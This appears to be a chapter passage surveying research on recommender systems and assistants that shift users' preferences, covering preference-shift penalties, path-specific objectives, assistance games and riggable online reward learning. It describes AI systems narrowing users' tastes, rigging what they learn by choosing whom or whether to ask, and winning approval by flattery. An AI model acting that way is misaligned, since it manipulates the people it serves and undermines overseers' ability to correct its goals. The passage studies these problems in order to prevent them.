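Engineers can let the system plan ahead but penalise it for changing people's preferences, instead of limiting how far ahead it looks. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do this in three steps. They first train a model of users on past records of what a service offered and what people chose. The model infers preferences by assuming that people pick an item more often the better it suits them. Next they run a new policy on the simulated users to see how their preferences change. Finally they compare the result with a "safe" baseline and penalise the difference.

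The penalty is the gap between what the chosen items are worth to the person the user has become and what they would be worth to her under the baseline. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines: her initial preferences, and those she would have developed with a random feed, which they call natural. Subtracting a third of each gap from engagement gives the average of three values,

(value now + value by initial preferences + value by random-feed preferences) / 3.

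A month of gossip was worth $12 to Ruth by her June preferences and $2 by her January ones. If a random feed would not have changed her tastes, the gossip scores (12 + 2 + 2) / 3, or about $5.30. The varied viewing she began with scores $10, so the penalised system leaves her tastes as they were.

To test this, the researchers needed to know users' true preferences, so they simulated the users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and users drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users choose less randomly when their tastes are at two particular points on the circle, so a recommender gets more reward by moving them there. The table gives the results of "oracle" training, in which the policies learned from the simulated users themselves instead of a model of them.

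| Value of the items chosen, judged by | Myopic | RL | Myopic with penalty | RL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, RL chose items that users valued once it had changed their preferences, but that were worth slightly less than nothing by their earlier preferences. With the penalty, it chose items that were worth a good deal by all three standards. The ranking is unsurprising, since the penalised policy was trained on the same three quantities that the table reports, but it shows that one policy can satisfy all three reasonably well. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that few companies would accept unless they had to.

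No real company has an oracle. When the researchers trained and judged policies with a user model learned from records, the penalised policy still performed better. But the model overestimated the value, by initial preferences, of the policy that shifted people's preferences most. Its estimate was 1.28, while the true value was −0.08. A company that used the model as a safety check would underestimate the shifts it was trying to detect.

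The system's designers choose the baseline, and so decide which changes count as suspect. Ashton and Franklin object that designers can't do this without knowing people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. As an example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually got him to like mushrooms by showing him recipes would benefit him, but the penalty would discourage it. They argue that keeping someone's taste the same when he wants it to change is also a harm.

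The designers must also choose the weight, which works like an internal tax rate. In the click example, the system stops narrowing people once the penalty for each conversion reaches 1.7 clicks. A stricter design would drop the weight and forbid any departure from the baseline. When Carroll and colleagues tried that rule on their small examples, doing nothing was the only policy that qualified in most of them.

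### Leaving one path out of the count

A penalty discourages the system from changing people whether or not it gains from the change, while *path-specific objectives* remove only the gain. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from a graph of causes and effects. One arrow runs from the recommender's action to Ruth's clicks, because she clicks on what suits her. Another runs from the action to her tastes, and a third from her tastes to her later clicks. Ordinary RL counts clicks from both routes. Under a path-specific objective, engineers delete the arrow from action to tastes when they score an action. They estimate how many clicks the action would bring if her tastes had developed as they would under some default action.

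In the click example, the default is an ordinary item, which leaves her tastes broad. A shifting item then scores

0.3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8,

because the later clicks count as those of a broad user, even if she has in fact become narrow. An ordinary item scores 5, so the system prefers it. If Ruth's tastes narrow for some other reason, such as a new job in a bakery, the system can respond and show her more bread.

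Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same point with a robot on its way to an ice-cream that is melting. A person blocks the short path, and pushing him into the river would open it. An ordinary agent pushes him in and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent takes the long way round for 1 point, because it scores every plan as if he were still standing there. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short path. (The reward says nothing about rescuing him.)

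They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to harm it through deliberate action. Their example is political beliefs. This definition avoids the main obstacle to pricing tastes, which was deciding which ones are good. But someone still has to decide which parts of a person are delicate. In their test, they protected users' interests but not users' loyalty to the service, because they thought a company may fairly earn loyalty by serving people well.

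The test used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service and dealt directly with retraining. At each round, the outer loop kept the versions that would have earned the most reward from users whose interests the recommender had not changed. Users' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary selection, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Swapping learners between users looked better at first but ended with more drift.

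Users' preferences still drifted. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so an accurate recommender narrows their interests even though it gains nothing from doing so, and even a random one has some effect. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method makes people safe only if the delicate thing is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely damage it. The lurid item does not meet this condition. It earns 0.6 clicks and scores 0.6 + 4.5 = 5.1 against 5, so the system shows it for the click alone.

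Beyond a single step, no experiment on users can measure how much of the reward came from the change in their tastes, because nobody can observe Ruth watching the new videos with her old tastes. Engineers have to estimate that amount with a model of how users change, as they do for the penalty.

### Machines that don't know the goal

Russell's own alternative is the *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine act in the same world and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts out uncertain about the function and narrows down the possibilities by watching what the person does, including what she asks for and what she corrects.

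Russell cites a result that such a machine never loses by letting a person switch it off, provided the person acts on what she wants. Suppose the machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the machine waits and lets her stop it when the action is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine that was certain of her wishes would gain nothing by waiting. The advantage also depends on her judgement. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4.

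For years researchers could solve only tiny games of this kind, with ten or so possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, studied a much larger one in the building game Minecraft. An assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A standard RL algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong. The paper's own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, has one part that predicts the goal and the player's next actions, and another that plans using those predictions.

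| Simulated player | Share of house finished | Player's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.8% | 200 |
| With standard RL assistant | 71.6% | 203 |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 |

It also saved work for real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built the walls too high and a player knocked out one block, it removed the rest of the extra row.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the true goal and not on the player's approval. That is right in Minecraft, where the plan of the house is fixed before the game starts and the assistant cannot alter it. But an assistant could alter Ruth's tastes, so the gradual moulding that Russell worries about remains possible. He compares it to the way culture and propaganda fit people to existing power structures, and asks whether a machine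 should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average.

If the game scores the machine by what Ruth wants at each moment, the machine again scores 8 with a narrow Ruth and 5 with a broad one, so it gains by narrowing her. Scoring it by what she wanted at the start removes that gain but can hold her to those wants when she would otherwise have changed them herself. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its reward from a man with unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, though he might have come to question them by himself.

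In a related approach, the system doesn't need to guess the person's goal. Russell points out that a machine that knows nothing about someone's preferences can still help by increasing the range of things she can do. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase its user's power to bring about changes, using only existing text and no ratings. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong rival assistant 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share of them. An assistant judged by this standard gains nothing by making anyone easier to please. It is less clear how the standard would apply to recommending an evening's videos, when Ruth wants something to watch and already has plenty of power to choose.

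### When the learner can rig the lesson

Assistance games belong to a wider family of systems that learn their reward while already acting on it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how this goes wrong with the example of a child choosing a career. The child will adopt whichever goal a parent names, and success is worth 10 points as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", its best plan is to ask the mother. It would do so even if asking her lost it 1 point whichever career followed, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, so it would give up reward to hear an answer it already knew.

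A learning process is *riggable* if the learner's choices can push what it is expected to learn in one direction. It is *uninfluenceable* if what it learns depends only on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not alter. By February, what Ruth wanted in January is such a fact, because the feed can no longer change it, but what she will say in June is not if the feed has five months to influence her.

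An agent can also rig what it learns by not asking. In one of their simulations, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but until the agent asks, it gives each career half the weight. It therefore values going straight for the banker's money at 4.9, which is half of the reward of 10, minus 0.1 for the step it takes. Asking first would earn it at most 0.7, so it never asks. By the standard its parents would have given it, it earns −0.1. Similarly, a recommender that controls when to show a satisfaction survey might learn to show it only after videos that people usually like.

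Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the agent's goal by a situation it cannot affect. If we tell it to pursue whatever goal we will write down in an hour, it can try to influence what we write. But if we tell it to pursue the goal we *would* have written had we never switched it on, it gains nothing by influencing us. The drawback is that we can't correct its goal afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for anyone who wants to keep revising the objective, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend on the basis of their theorem, because a capable system could try to steer every revision.

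Commercial pressure favours learning online. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) trains a language model on feedback while the model is producing replies, and chooses the replies whose ratings will be most informative. The paper suggests this could require 1,000 times less data than collecting the feedback beforehand, which gives developers less reason to finalise the reward before people use the system. Learning online in this way doesn't make the training rigged, because a learner scored on one reply at a time has little to gain from influencing later raters.

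### Telling the feed what to do

A user could also state her goal directly instead of leaving the system to infer it. Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta system that lets people edit a plain-language list of their interests, and *Alexandria* (2025) lets them say which values should move posts up or down. Ruth might write "more painting, no celebrity quarrels".

How much this changes the incentive depends on what the company still rewards. If the instruction only filters the candidates and the system ranks the rest by long-run clicks, the system has the same incentive as in the click example, but only within painting videos. If the system is scored on following the instruction as written, it gains nothing from changing Ruth's tastes until she edits the text. A system with a long horizon could then gain by leading her to write an instruction that is easier to follow, which is Armstrong's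 problem again. Still, unlike clicks, the text leaves a dated record in her own words, which she can compare with what she would write now.

People also contradict their own instructions. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. A company could let people decide in advance how hard an instruction should be to undo, for example by requiring them to wait until the next morning to relax it. That delay would help Ruth stop at ten, but it would not help if her tastes had changed and the change lasted until morning.

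Ashton and Franklin suggest that the recommender should start the exchange by showing a user what it has inferred and which viewing led to that inference. Someone who watched several 1970s musicals could say that this was a passing phase, and the system would treat that viewing as an anomaly. The answers would provide some of the meta-preferences that a penalty needs. The main drawback is the effort required of users, few of whom touch the controls they already have.

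### Compared with a ban

| Option | How people can still be changed | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Lurid items; long tests that pick a winner | Giving up some long-term value |
| Approval in advance | Flattery in a single step; misleading the overseer | Overseers who judge without seeing outcomes |
| Penalty on shifts | Shifts that the user model misses | A baseline, a weight and a user model |
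| Path-specific objective | Side effects | A baseline and a user model |
| Assistance game | Moulding, once goals can change | A good model of human behaviour |
| Written instructions | Influence on what people write | Users' time |

Several of these designs remove the system's gain from changing people, at least in simulation, though none guarantees that people stay as they were. Removing that gain is enough to weaken the case for banning RL outright. But the evidence is limited, because researchers have tested the penalty and the path-specific objective only on simulated users, and the successful assistance game was about houses.

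A ban also leaves side effects in place, since a supervised ranker will show the lurid item too. The loss to viewers would depend on the ban's scope. If it covered only recommenders, as Russell suggested, the loss would probably be small. The gains that YouTube reported from its learned ranking function were each below 1 per cent, and a supervised ranker could do most of what that function does.

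For chat assistants the loss would be much larger. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, 2025) surveys the use of RL to pre-train models and to teach them to follow instructions and reason. Much of the training in reasoning rewards a correct proof or a working program, so there is nobody for the model to manipulate. A ban on all RL would give up those abilities for no benefit to users. It would also outlaw Russell's alternative, because AssistanceZero is an RL algorithm. A ban on rewards from human approval would be better targeted, but developers also use those rewards to teach assistants to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Ratings by other models could replace only part of that human feedback.

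A more basic obstacle to enforcement is that a developer can get the same result without using anything called RL. The chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in the experiments of Williams and colleagues was trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which many engineers would not class as RL. Ordinary supervised training can also produce this result. Suppose a model flatters in 10 per cent of its replies and users always prefer flattery. The developer generates two replies to each message, keeps the one users prefer, and trains the model to imitate the replies it kept. If the share of flattering replies is f, each round raises it to 1 − (1 − f)², so over four rounds it rises from 10 per cent to 19, 34, 57 and 81 per cent. Every round is supervised learning, so an inspector who searched the code for RL would find none.

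A rule could instead restrict what may count towards a system's score. It might bar a company from rewarding a system, or choosing between versions of it, based on anything users do more than a day after the system acted on them. An inspector could check compliance from the dates in the training data and the records of product tests, whatever the company called its method. The rule would cover long-horizon RL, month-long tests and forecasts of return visits. But it would also stop YouTube from rewarding a system for avoiding clickbait whose bad effects appear only after three weeks, and it would not stop a chatbot from winning approval by flattery within a single conversation.
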